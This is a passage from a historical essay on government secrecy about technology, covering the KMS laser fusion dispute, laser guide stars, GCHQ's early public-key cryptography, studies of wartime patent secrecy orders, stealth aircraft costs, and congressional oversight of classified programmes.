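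Hill (2001) describes a US microbolometer market led by three defence companies. Raytheon and BAE Systems made the sensors under licence from Honeywell, and DRS had just bought Boeing's operation. BAE's sensors had so far been used most in firefighting cameras, which can see through smoke. Raytheon made a standard version for a commercial camera that it produced with a Japanese partner, and kept a high-performance version for its military and dual-use products. Raytheon was therefore selling civilians a weaker product, but Hill does not make clear whether this was for security reasons or because the better sensor cost more.

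No official approved each civilian use inside the United States. The Pentagon had decided when to release the technology, Honeywell decided who could make it, and the licensees decided what to sell. This arrangement was looser than restricted production in the strict sense, because the sensor's technology was no longer classified. It resembles restricted production mainly in who benefited, since the firms that could have worked on the sensor in secret were also best placed to sell it.

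Honeywell's control over who could make uncooled sensors started to weaken within a decade. By 2001 the French company Sofradir had introduced a microbolometer made of amorphous silicon instead of vanadium oxide, for both commercial and dual-use customers. Raytheon had also developed a silicon version under American military contracts. The night-vision system it supplied for the 2000 Cadillac DeVille used a third material. Honeywell's patents covered important designs, but other companies could achieve the same result with different materials.

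Export controls on thermal imaging have lasted longer than its classification. American rules have long treated thermal cameras that show no more than nine frames a second much more leniently than faster ones, so manufacturers sell slowed-down models abroad. That rate is enough to find missing insulation in a wall, but it is poor for following a moving vehicle and much worse for guiding a missile towards one.

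## What happens when outsiders discover the same thing?

Honeywell's competitors developed their own thermal sensors after the Pentagon had released the technology, but outsiders sometimes discover a technology while it is still secret. A government can then bring their work under its own rules, silence them, stay quiet and let them continue, or declassify its own scientists' work. The American and British governments used all four responses across three cases: laser fusion, artificial stars for telescopes, and a form of encryption that now protects much of the internet.

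### A fusion company and a secret programme

Laser fusion is meant to produce the reaction of a hydrogen bomb on a very small scale. A powerful pulse of light strikes a tiny pellet of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen. The pellet's surface boils off, and the recoil compresses the remaining fuel. *Laser Fusion* (Kidder, 2006) explains that the minimum laser energy needed to ignite the fuel falls with the square of the fuel's density, so fuel compressed to 1,000 times its normal density needs only a millionth of the energy.

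Kidder led the Livermore weapons laboratory's early work on laser fusion, which began in 1962, two years after the first laser. Hydrogen bombs compress their fuel before igniting it, so the Atomic Energy Commission let its scientists talk about heating fuel with lasers but not about compressing it to high density. In 1968 Kidder published calculations for a sphere of gas that a laser only heated. He thinks other researchers must have found it very odd that Livermore ignored something as basic as compression.

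Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, made the same discovery from outside. The commission had sent him to a fusion conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, where, he recalled, the people working on lasers were not thinking about implosion. He then simulated a laser shining on a sphere of fuel. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), he said he had expected the beam to vaporise the surface and that the implosion surprised him. Wellerstein pressed him on this because Brueckner had been a consultant at Los Alamos in 1953 and already knew how a hydrogen bomb compresses its fuel.

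Brueckner took the idea to Keeve Siegel, a physicist turned businessman who ran KMS Industries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In October 1969 Brueckner told the government what they were doing, and officials ordered both men to stop at once. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports Wellerstein's research, explains that officials thought Brueckner was trying to profit from what he had learned as a government contractor. When the two men persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail.

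### Whose idea was it?

James Tuck, a fusion researcher at Los Alamos, accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Brueckner answered that nobody had told him of any such work at the laboratories, and that the laboratories had no patents on it. Even in 2008 he was not sure that they had done the work.

Livermore had the idea first. Kidder reproduces part of a programme description that the laboratory sent to the commission in October 1963, which already mentions "suitable implosion and ignition configurations". This does not show that Brueckner copied anyone. Kidder also reprints a letter of May 1962 from Livermore's director, John Foster, to Brueckner, who was then head of research at a defence institute in Washington. Foster wrote that high-power lasers might have important applications to the laboratory's work, and asked for help in keeping up with the technology. He did not mention fusion,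 though a reader who knew how hydrogen bombs worked might have guessed that he meant it.

Brueckner eventually accepted that his knowledge of the bomb must have influenced his laser designs in some way. Probably no one will be able to give a more exact answer, because a physicist who knows how a bomb works cannot set that knowledge aside before starting a new calculation, or prove afterwards that it made no difference.

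### A contract for no money

The commission claimed control of Brueckner's work under the born-secret doctrine, which covers nuclear information even when a private citizen thinks of it. But it had reason to avoid testing that claim. In a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the commission's historian, Richard Hewlett, described its five-year attempt to write a regulation for private nuclear research. The New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile support" for such a limit on people's rights and thought the regulation unconstitutional. The commissioners set the regulation aside in January 1969, nine months before they had to deal with KMS.

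They fell back on a type of contract from the 1950s, under which the commission paid nothing. KMS would finance its own research and accept the secrecy rules as terms of the contract, so no judge had to decide whether the rules applied to the company without a contract. The commission's lawyers had criticised this approach in 1967. They thought that a government should control people through published rules that applied equally to everyone, and that negotiating with each company separately was "an inappropriate method of governing".

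Brueckner's papers suggest that KMS could employ only American citizens, and nobody who had worked on military lasers. The second condition would have ruled out many of the best candidates. In 2008, Brueckner did not remember either condition. He remembered the commission as strict but reasonable and thought it had delayed the company by only a few months, but Wellerstein notes that the letters from the time give a different impression.

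KMS could apply for patents, and the commission's director of classification had advised Brueckner to do so. Brueckner applied for a patent on a fuel pellet in July 1970, and the patent office granted it in October 1981.

### Officials argue about what to release

By November 1970 the commission knew that KMS was not the only outsider working on laser fusion. In *Laser Classification Panel* (McCool, 1970), a draft letter to prospective advisers warned that American scientists outside the programme, and some abroad, were doing extensive work in the field. Some of the Americans seemed to be following the same paths as the weapons designers.

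In *Classification of Laser-Induced Thermonuclear Explosives* (1970), Haussmann, a senior weapons scientist at Livermore, argued for keeping the subject secret. He worried about bombs that would need no fission trigger. Most early experiments on them would need only a laboratory and trivial amounts of nuclear material, so the United States might face an "Nth organization" problem as well as the familiar danger of another country getting the bomb. He doubted that laser fusion would produce economical electricity, and even questioned whether anyone outside the weapons laboratories should work on it.

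The outside advisers nevertheless leaned towards release. *Laser Classification Panel* (McCool, 1971) records that both weapons laboratories and the Defense Department responded in May 1971 by warning of the dangers, though Livermore's director, Michael May, also suggested asking whether releasing much of the technology would serve the country better than keeping it secret. The commission's director of classification saw no emergency, because KMS seemed "content to operate" under its contract. According to Scienceline, however, Siegel leaked information to the press about his company's invention and complained that the government was trying to silence him.

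In September 1971 the Soviet scientist Nikolai Basov told a conference in Hull, England, that laser implosions could compress fuel by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which made the secret much harder to defend. The commission lifted its ban on discussing high compression later that year. In May 1972 John Nuckolls and three colleagues from Livermore presented their calculations in Montreal, and *Nature* published them that September.

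They described a bare droplet of fuel, which officials thought revealed nothing important about weapons. The commission kept a second method, indirect drive, secret. In indirect drive, the laser heats the inside of a small metal cavity, and X-rays from the cavity's walls compress the fuel. This method is much closer to the design of a hydrogen bomb.

Scienceline presents the Montreal talk as the government's answer to Siegel's leaks, whereas Kidder credits Basov. The timing supports Kidder's account, since the commission changed the rule soon after Basov spoke, but Siegel's publicity may have made officials more willing to let Livermore publish. Either way, the disclosure seriously hurt KMS, because any competitor could now read the basic idea. Brueckner was upset that the Livermore paper included things the rules had stopped him from saying.

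KMS had a fair complaint, because the commission decided what the company could publish and also owned the laboratory KMS was competing with. But Livermore's scientists had a grievance too. They had worked on the idea for years and obeyed an order not to discuss it, and then KMS claimed it as an invention.

### Neutrons, and then decline

On 1 May 1974, KMS beat Livermore to one result when its laser produced neutrons from fusion in a compressed pellet. Livermore followed in December. Staats (1978), in *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc*, a review by the head of Congress's audit office, calls KMS's neutrons the first from laser fusion in the United States and notes that private investors had paid for all the company's work until the May result. Bartman (2026), in *Fusion from then to now*, a history from Los Alamos, calls the result the first laser-induced fusion anywhere.

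KMS announced the result on 13 May, according to Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974). Time reported that the company called it a "definitive step" towards taming fusion. But the pellets released far less energy than the laser put in. In August 1973 KMS had told shareholders that it expected to break even by the end of that year. Brueckner's calculations had suggested that a thousand joules of laser light would ignite the fuel, but he later said they were wrong by a factor of a thousand. He went back to his university in 1974. Siegel suffered a fatal stroke in 1975 while asking a congressional committee for support.

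Secrecy does not explain this failure, since Livermore's 1972 paper also predicted that a thousand joules might be enough to break even. Kidder had estimated in 1966 that ignition with a modest gain would take three million joules. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore used 2.05 million joules in December 2022, when it first got more fusion energy from a pellet than its laser had delivered. Seeing the 1966 estimate might have deterred investors, but Livermore's own scientists had seen it and were still optimistic six years later.

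The government then absorbed KMS more completely by funding its work, beginning in February 1975. Federal funding had reached about $22 million three years later. Staats reports that the company's laser could produce at most about a quarter of the power its contract specified, and that dirt on the optics reduced this further. KMS was much better at making the pellets, and the Energy Department gave it a role supporting the national laboratories. Mehlhorn (2024) recounts in *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy and Xcimer Energy* that KMS closed in 1993 after losing its pellet-making contract to competitors.

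Officials released the indirect method in stages. In 1980, after the lawsuit over *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, they declassified only the statement that radiation could compress the fuel in both bombs and laser targets. In December 1993 the Energy Department decided to release much more. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reports that by then foreign researchers were publishing results that in many cases duplicated secret American ones. Mehlhorn dates the release of Livermore's indirect method to 1992, perhaps referring to an earlier step.

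### Laser fusion firms today

Private companies now build openly on the laboratories' results. *Inertia Enterprises formed to commercialize fusion energy* (2025) reports that Inertia, founded in San Francisco that August, has licensed nearly 200 patents and plans to develop Livermore's approach. Annie Kritcher, who led the design of the successful 2022 experiment, co-founded the company under a special arrangement with Livermore. In 1969, by contrast, officials treated Brueckner's move from weapons work to a fusion company almost as theft.

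Among other firms, Xcimer is developing a cheaper high-energy laser, and HB11 wants to use hydrogen and boron as fuel. Mehlhorn, who advises both, sees two large gaps between the Livermore experiment and a power station. Livermore's laser turns about 0.5% of the electricity it draws into light. A power station's laser would need to convert 7–15% and fire at least once every two seconds, day and night. Bartman wrote in April 2026 that private investment in fusion was reaching a record, but that no reactor had yet shown it could produce power economically.

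### Stars made with a laser

Light from a star reaches the top of the atmosphere as flat waves. Pockets of warmer and cooler air then delay some parts of each wave more than others, and the pattern of delays changes every few thousandths of a second. This makes stars twinkle and blurs photographs of them. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), a 10-metre telescope could in principle resolve detail 50 times finer than the air allows even on the best nights.

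In 1953, the astronomer Horace Babcock proposed adaptive optics as a remedy for atmospheric blurring. The telescope measures the light from a bright star next to the object being observed. The star should look like a point, so any distortion shows how the air is affecting the light at that moment. Small pistons then push a flexible mirror into the opposite shape, which cancels the distortion for both the star and the object. The guide star has to be bright enough to measure very quickly, and close enough to the object for its light to pass through the same air. In visible light, less than 1% of the sky has a star that meets both conditions.

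In 1981 Julius Feinleib, who worked for a small optics company in Massachusetts, sent DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a classified proposal to make the star with a laser. Air molecules a few kilometres up scatter some of the beam back towards the ground, and the telescope can use the bright spot as its guide. But light from a spot so low spreads out in a cone on its way down and misses some of the air that starlight crosses. The resulting error grows with the size of the telescope.

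In 1982, Will Happer found a way to reduce this error, in a classified report for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. A thin layer of sodium atoms surrounds the Earth at a height of 90–100 kilometres, far above nearly all the turbulence. A laser tuned to the yellow light that sodium absorbs makes these atoms glow. They shine more than 10,000 times brighter than air at that height would under the same laser.

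An artificial star cannot be used to measure a shift of the whole image. The air bends the laser beam on its way up as much as it bends the returning light, so the spot seems to stay still. The telescope still needs a real star for that measurement, though a much fainter one will do.

The Pentagon wanted to use the technique to photograph satellites and aim laser weapons at them. It was also obviously useful to astronomers, and some people at the 1982 meeting regretted that they could not share it with them. Military researchers tested Feinleib's method in 1983 and Happer's in 1984, and in 1988 they first used an artificial star to sharpen an image.

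Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, two astronomers in France, published the same basic idea in 1985. The American government had no authority over them, and an official comment would have drawn attention to their paper, so the government stayed quiet for six years. In 1987 Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner of the University of Illinois made a sodium star above Hawaii, not knowing that the military had already done so. They could not focus their laser well enough to measure the air, and then went two years without funding.

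### Why the Pentagon told the astronomers

Robert Fugate, who led the Air Force's experiments, gave the American Institute of Physics several reasons for the May 1991 release. Researchers inside the programme were following the open literature and talking to Wayne van Citters, who managed funding for astronomical instruments at the National Science Foundation. They saw that astronomers were about to repeat much of their work and that taxpayers would pay for it twice. The Cold War was also ending, and Fugate doubted that the release would have been possible otherwise. By then the military had cancelled the ground-based laser weapon for which it had developed much of the technology.

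Even so, it took about a year. William Thompson, an adviser at Fugate's laboratory, had to write new classification rules that satisfied the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department.

Fugate announced the results at an astronomy meeting in Seattle on 27 May. In *Revolutionary Imaging*, Duffner, the Air Force laboratory's historian, describes nearly 400 people crowding in to see two pictures of the same double star, one blurred and one sharp. He presents this as a triumph, as it was for most of the audience. It must have felt different to Laird Thompson, who had resumed his experiments in 1990 and was working towards measurements that the Air Force had made eight years earlier.

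Within months of the release, the European Southern Observatory gave laser stars a higher priority because the American results had shown that they worked, and Livermore scientists began adapting a powerful laser that the government had built to enrich uranium. Astronomers had an easier task than the military and could use slower, cheaper equipment. A telescope tracking a satellite in low orbit turns so fast that the air it looks through changes 10 to 100 times more quickly than when it follows a star. This difference may have helped the case for release, since sharing the method did not require sharing the fastest components.

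### A cipher with a public key

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to share a secret key beforehand. Armies and embassies had to deliver these keys to thousands of places, at great expense and some risk. Public-key cryptography avoids the need to share a secret key in advance. The recipient makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it.

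In a toy example, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with a second number, which here is also 3. To send the message "4", the sender calculates 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient multiplies seven 31s together, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The private key is 7 because multiplying it by the second published number gives 21, which is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the 7 in the same way. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to split their product.

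James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and protects the government's own. In January 1970 he argued in a secret paper that encryption of this kind was possible, but he could not find suitable mathematics. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, solved the problem in 1973 with a special case of the method above. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. GCHQ shared the work with the NSA but did not use it at the time, partly because the equipment was too slow for the calculations.

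Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public keys in 1976, along with a method of agreeing on keys that was essentially the same as Williamson's. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had been working independently on the same problem since 1974. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the cipher now called RSA, which includes Cocks's as a special case. Diffie and Hellman had also seen that public keys would allow digital signatures, which the GCHQ papers had not developed.

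### Silence in Britain, threats in America

GCHQ stayed quiet and did not contest the American patent on RSA, although Williamson later said he had wanted it to. The NSA was less restrained. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the main American engineering society that publishing cryptography research might break export laws. The researchers took legal advice and presented their work anyway. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two other encryption inventions, one by a professor in Wisconsin and one by a group in Seattle. It withdrew both orders within months, after public protests.

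According to the House Committee on Government Operations, secrecy orders force private inventors either to publish an idea and lose ownership of it, or to apply for a patent and risk losing control of it to the government. The RSA inventors largely avoided this choice because American law allowed a patent application within a year of publication. *Scientific American* described their cipher in August 1977, and MIT applied for a patent that December. A secrecy order would have been pointless by then, but publishing first prevented them from getting patents in most other countries.

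GCHQ acknowledged its discovery in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Cocks described it at a conference, and the agency released the early papers along with an account Ellis had written in 1987. In it, Ellis explained that scientists normally want to publish first, but that a cryptographer gets the most value from a discovery by keeping opponents ignorant of it. By 1997 there was little left to hide from opponents, since companies had been selling public-key products for years.

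### What made each response likely

American officials could claim authority over KMS because its work was nuclear, but no born-secret doctrine covered telescopes or ciphers. President Carter's 1978 executive order barred officials from classifying private research unless it drew on secrets the researcher had been given or the government acquired ownership of it. The House Committee on Government Operations pointed out that the order left the patent secrecy law untouched, but an inventor who published without seeking a patent was hard to stop.

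Government attempts to silence people work best before publication and against those with something to lose. Brueckner was vulnerable because he had held government secrets and wanted to keep working with the laboratories. Diffie, who had no clearance and no patent application, was in a much stronger position. Trying to silence someone can also confirm that the idea is sound, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* did.

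A government can get outsiders to accept secrecy when they need something from it. KMS needed permission to build a reactor business, and later needed money. Like the laser enrichment company Silex, it wanted to sell a technology rather than publish it, whereas a university scientist who accepted secrecy would have given up publication, the main reward of the work.

A government loses little by staying quiet when the outsiders are abroad or have already published, and it avoids confirming that they are right. Silence becomes harder to defend when the government's own scientists want to speak. The gap between open discovery and official release was about three years for laser compression, six for laser guide stars and 21 for public-key cryptography. Livermore wanted recognition for its work, and the Air Force researchers could point out that others were about to waste public money. GCHQ was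 not competing for credit or funding, and outsiders had already completed the work.

Three cases are too few to show how often governments choose each response, and they are not a random sample, because all three secrets eventually came out. If an agency stays quiet about a discovery and never releases its files, nobody outside will know that the agency made it first.

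## What does the secrecy cost, and what does it protect?

When the Air Force released its research on laser guide stars, officials could point to astronomers who were about to pay to repeat the same experiments. Most of the harm from secrecy is harder to see, because nobody can list the inventions that would have followed if others had been able to read about the first. The best evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US government kept thousands of inventions secret and then released nearly all of them on a single day.

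### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940, seventeen months before the United States entered the war, Congress gave the patent office the power to impose secrecy orders. The orders worked much like today's, except that they had no expiry date and inventors could not appeal.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by the economist Gross (2022), reconstructs the programme from government archives. Examiners sent any application that might matter for defence to reviewers from four agencies. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war and whether the enemy could use the information. A single agency could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift one early.

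Army lawyers counted 11,182 secrecy orders by mid-June 1945, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. Between 2005 and 2015, the rate was about one in 5,000. Among wartime radar applications that eventually became patents, 38% had been secret, and the share peaked at 61% in one year. Orders were also common in cryptography and synthetic rubber.

Companies disliked the orders for commercial reasons. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), reported that its contractors feared foreign firms would reach the world market first. National Cash Register risked losing patent rights in Britain because the American order forbade it to pursue an application there.

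The patent office cancelled almost all the secrecy orders effective 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear inventions.

### Comparing long secrets with short ones

Gross measures follow-on invention mainly by citations. When patent examiners assess an application, they list earlier inventions that closely resemble it, so a patent with many citations probably had many successors. The secret patents later received over 50% more citations than typical patents of the same type and year. This doesn't show that secrecy helped, because officials had deliberately picked out the important inventions, which would have attracted more citations anyway.

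Gross addresses this by using the common end date. An invention filed in 1940 might stay secret for five years, and one filed in early 1945 for only a few months. For each filing year, he compares the secret patents with others in the same technical class, including some 13,000 that officials reviewed and cleared. If the secret patents do worse the longer they stayed secret, secrecy is the likely cause, unless officials became more selective as the war went on, and Gross finds no sign that they did. He leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after the mass release.

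Among inventors without an OSRD contract, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents the reviewers had let through, while those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The difference between the two years is 12.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 22. This is a moderate effect, given that 86% of all these inventors' patents were cited at least once. The secret patents from 1945 also received about 1.65 times as many total citations as those from 1940 according to the paper's text, or 1.77 times according to its table.

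The effect on OSRD contractors was too small to detect, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. For all patent holders together, the swing was only 3 points and could easily be due to chance. The harm therefore seems to have fallen on patent holders outside the war effort.

The gap was also temporary. It is widest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, and fades after that. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of inventions, which suggests that other inventors came back to the ideas once they could read about them.

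The patent office began printing citations only in February 1947, so the record misses earlier citations. Gross therefore also counted how often later patent titles used words, such as "radar", that first appeared in titles during the war. The results are in the same direction, but fewer than 100 of the words came from secret patents, so the margins of error are wide.

*Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2023) finds a larger effect from peacetime secrecy orders. It covers American inventions filed between 1982 and 2000 that were kept secret for four years on average. Because these inventions had no patents to cite while they were secret, the study uses the older patents on which they built. It compares those with similar patents that had received the same number of citations up to the year of the order. While the order lasted, the line of research affected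 by secrecy produced about 40% fewer new inventions, and the shortfall continued after the order ended.

This study compares secrecy with openness, whereas Gross could compare only longer secrecy with shorter. But many of its patents date from around the end of the Cold War, when military research was shrinking anyway, and that could explain the drop. Firms outside the defence industry showed a similar drop, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

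### Firms that moved away, and products that did not appear

The latest version of Gross's study also found that companies changed what they worked on. If a company had patented in a field before the war, its chance of patenting there again was about 2.5 to 3 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of its wartime applications that officials made secret. This held in each five-year period up to 1960, fifteen years after nearly all the orders had ended. In the last period, the margin of error puts the difference between about 1 and 4 points. The difference was larger for companies with fewer than 20 earlier patents, and Gross could not reliably detect one for those with more.

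Companies may have stopped inventing in those fields, or kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards the first explanation, because large firms are usually the ones that switch from patents to trade secrets, and here small firms reacted most. Moving a laboratory to a new subject is expensive, and a small company that had done so may have had little reason to move back. Congress also made secrecy orders a permanent peacetime power in 1951, so the risk of receiving one remained.

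To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war.

| Du Pont catalogue | Terms from secret patents (out of 45) | Other new terms (out of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

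If the secret terms had been as common as the others in 1944, about four would have been expected in the catalogues. None appeared, but by the mid-1950s the difference had almost disappeared. The result is suggestive, but it covers one company and very few terms, most of them from other firms' patents. It is also weaker in one version of the search that allows for scanning errors in the old catalogues. Customers may not have lost much, since another product could have done the same job.

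### Did the secrecy help win the war?

Gross shows that the secret technology stayed largely out of print. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in books than other new patent words. Afterwards, their use rose by about 0.4 per million words relative to the others, with a margin of error ranging from almost zero to 0.8. The timing of this rise fits the mass release well.

But other restrictions also kept these words out of books. The armed forces classified their own work on the same subjects, and newspapers followed a voluntary censorship code, so "radar" would probably have been rare in print even without the patent programme. When Gross looked at the text of other patents instead of books, words from patents that reviewers had left open also became more common after 1945, which secrecy orders cannot explain.

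The larger gap is that the study has no information about the enemy. Germany had its own radar and was making synthetic rubber on an industrial scale before the war, so hiding American patents on these subjects may have kept little from it. To show that the secrecy helped the war effort, a historian would have to find inventions that Germany or Japan lacked, could have built, and would have learned about from an American patent. Gross does not claim to have done this.

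The study also cannot establish whether the country as a whole invented less. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew fast before and after the war. They dipped between 1946 and 1948, but the government was also winding down its wartime research then.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that his own part of the war effort had lost more than it gained from secrecy. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he recalls that three military projects needed the same mathematical result, on a type of equation he had helped to solve. Because the projects had different levels of secrecy, each had to discover the result for itself, which wasted at least six months to a year. Wiener doubted that an enemy could easily have done as much harm with the result. He was not neutral about the value of sharing his work, but Gross's citations could never measure a loss of this kind, because it happened inside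 the secret programmes.

### What secrecy cost the stealth programme

Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 bomber. The programme eventually cost around $45 billion, so security would account for about $6 billion of that. Investigating one employee for a high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, during which the company paid someone who could not yet work on the aircraft.

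The estimate leaves out how much work slowed when colleagues could not talk to each other. Northrop's designers and production workers shared a building, but classification still created a barrier between them.

One benefit of secrecy was speed. Lockheed flew its first stealth prototype 20 months after signing the contract and the F-117 after 31 months. Westwick credits secrecy with part of this, because it kept away most of Congress and most of the auditors and procurement officers who normally supervise a military contract. It also protected the small stealth teams from the caution of their own companies.

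The B-2 makes it harder to believe that secrecy generally speeds up development. It was just as secret as the F-117, but it first flew in 1989, eight years after Northrop won the contract. By the mid-1980s its rising cost had drawn political attention, and its engineers were complaining about constant audits. The comparison isn't fair, because the B-2 was a much larger and more difficult aircraft, but it suggests that Lockheed was quick partly because its aircraft were small, its team was experienced and the F-117 borrowed many parts from existing planes. A small unclassified project with few auditors might have been just as quick, but nobody ran one for comparison.

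### Paying for a secret that everyone has heard of

A government that acknowledges a secret programme still pays for guards, clearances and barriers between colleagues. This spending now buys less protection, because rivals know that the goal can be reached.

Once a government acknowledges a classified technology, keeping the details secret holds back foreign rivals, but also domestic companies that could have used them. Only the domestic companies must also obey the government's secrecy laws. When Harold Brown confirmed in 1980 that stealth aircraft had flown, an American manufacturer outside the programme learned as much as a Soviet design bureau did. Either could start work on its own version, but only the American company risked a secrecy order if it tried to patent what it found.

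Secrecy about details can still be worth having. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet defence institute, developed most of the theory that helped American designers calculate how an aircraft scatters radar. He published it openly in Russian, and the US Air Force translated it. Soviet officials had apparently seen nothing in it worth hiding, and their main adversary used it to build aircraft that Soviet radar could hardly detect. However, Ufimtsev had been following American research that was also unclassified, so stricter secrecy on both sides might have left neither country with the theory.

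Officials do not usually reconsider a secret when its value falls. An official wrote in 1945 that wartime reviewers naturally preferred to "play it safe" and leave an order in force. They would have taken the blame for a leak, while the burden of an unnecessary order fell on a company they would probably never meet. In 1982 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended strict controls on narrow, clearly defined areas. This is sensible, but it relies on the same cautious officials to keep the areas narrow.

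### Is knowing that it works the most valuable part?

Wiener made the classic argument that the existence of a technology is itself valuable information. He wrote that the largest single item of information the United States could reveal about atomic explosives was "that they exist". A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. Wiener expected that, with this assurance, scientists anywhere in the world could build a bomb within a few years.

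Knowing that a weapon is possible lowers how much it must be worth to justify trying to build it. Suppose an attempt costs $2 billion, and a government thinks there is a 20% chance that the weapon is possible. On average, the attempt pays only if the weapon would be worth more than $2 billion ÷ 0.2 = $10 billion. Once another country has used one, that threshold falls to $2 billion. But these figures assume that the government's own industry can do the work. If the government puts that chance at 1%, the weapon would have to be worth $1 trillion before the demonstration and $200 billion after it, and the government will probably not start in either case.

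The Soviet bomb is the obvious test of how much it helps a rival to know that a bomb is possible. The Soviet Union exploded one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but its spies had supplied much more than that fact. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a letter of September 1944 in which the head of the Soviet project mentions some 3,000 pages of new espionage material. A physicist who joined the intelligence service after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes. The speed of the Soviet project is therefore weak evidence of how much the fact alone helped. Stalin's timing is better evidence. He had received reports from spies for years but did not order an all-out effort until two weeks after Hiroshima, though the end of the war had also freed the money and people for it.

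In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory hired three physicists to design an atomic bomb from public sources. A weapons designer later told them that their bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) quotes one of them saying that their big advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists was that "we knew it could work". But they also had twenty years of published physics, including material from an American programme to spread civilian nuclear energy, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the results of any test they described. There was no second team with the same publications that did not know a bomb could work, so the experiment cannot show how much that knowledge helped and how much the publications did.

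The Energy Department seems to think it matters how confident would-be bomb-makers are. When it released the summary report on the Nth Country Experiment in 1995, it removed the whole bibliography and the conclusions about whether the design was workable. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) infers that reviewers did not want to make anyone more confident that they could build a bomb.

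The strongest evidence against Wiener is that a country that no longer doubts a bomb can be built still needs the materials, specialists and industry that Dennis lists in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) go further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if all the designers retired without training successors, building a bomb again would partly mean reinventing it, even though everyone would know that bombs had once worked. The wartime physicists had badly underestimated how hard the design work would be. According to an article in The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people.

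Stealth is a similar case. The Soviet Union had heard by 1980 that stealth worked, but it collapsed in 1991 without putting a stealth aircraft into service. Russia's first, the Su-57, entered service only in 2020. Lack of money explains some of the delay, and Westwick emphasises how difficult stealth aircraft are to manufacture.

Wiener's claim therefore holds best for a rival that already has the people, factories and materials and is held back mainly by doubt. Knowing that a weapon works can decide whether such a rival starts a programme, but it has much less effect on how long the programme takes. Wiener also complained that the United States had given this secret away "without the least inhibition", though it could have kept the secret only by never using the bomb.

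## Who can oversee a programme that is known but classified?

During the Second World War, some members of Congress asked where billions of dollars were going, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, put them off. They could hardly press him without knowing what they were asking about. Wellerstein notes that even Vice President Harry Truman did not learn the project's purpose until President Roosevelt died in April 1945.

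Once the public knows that a programme exists, legislators can ask what it costs, companies can sue over it, and citizens can argue about whether their country should have it. But they often need classified facts to get any further, and the agency they are questioning usually decides who may see those facts.

### Congress and the stealth budget

Hardly anyone in Congress knew about stealth aircraft in the programme's first years. The House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981) reports that "very few, if any" members knew after 1977. In late spring 1980 William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, extended access to more than a hundred members and officials of Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980). Congress wanted a new bomber by 1987, and some members suspected that Perry was overselling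 stealth to stop them ordering a conventional one, but they had little to judge by except what the Pentagon told them.

After Harold Brown publicly acknowledged stealth that August, every member of Congress could ask about it, but the acknowledgement did not oblige the Pentagon to answer. Westwick finds that Congress could not question the budget or call managers to testify until the mid-1980s.

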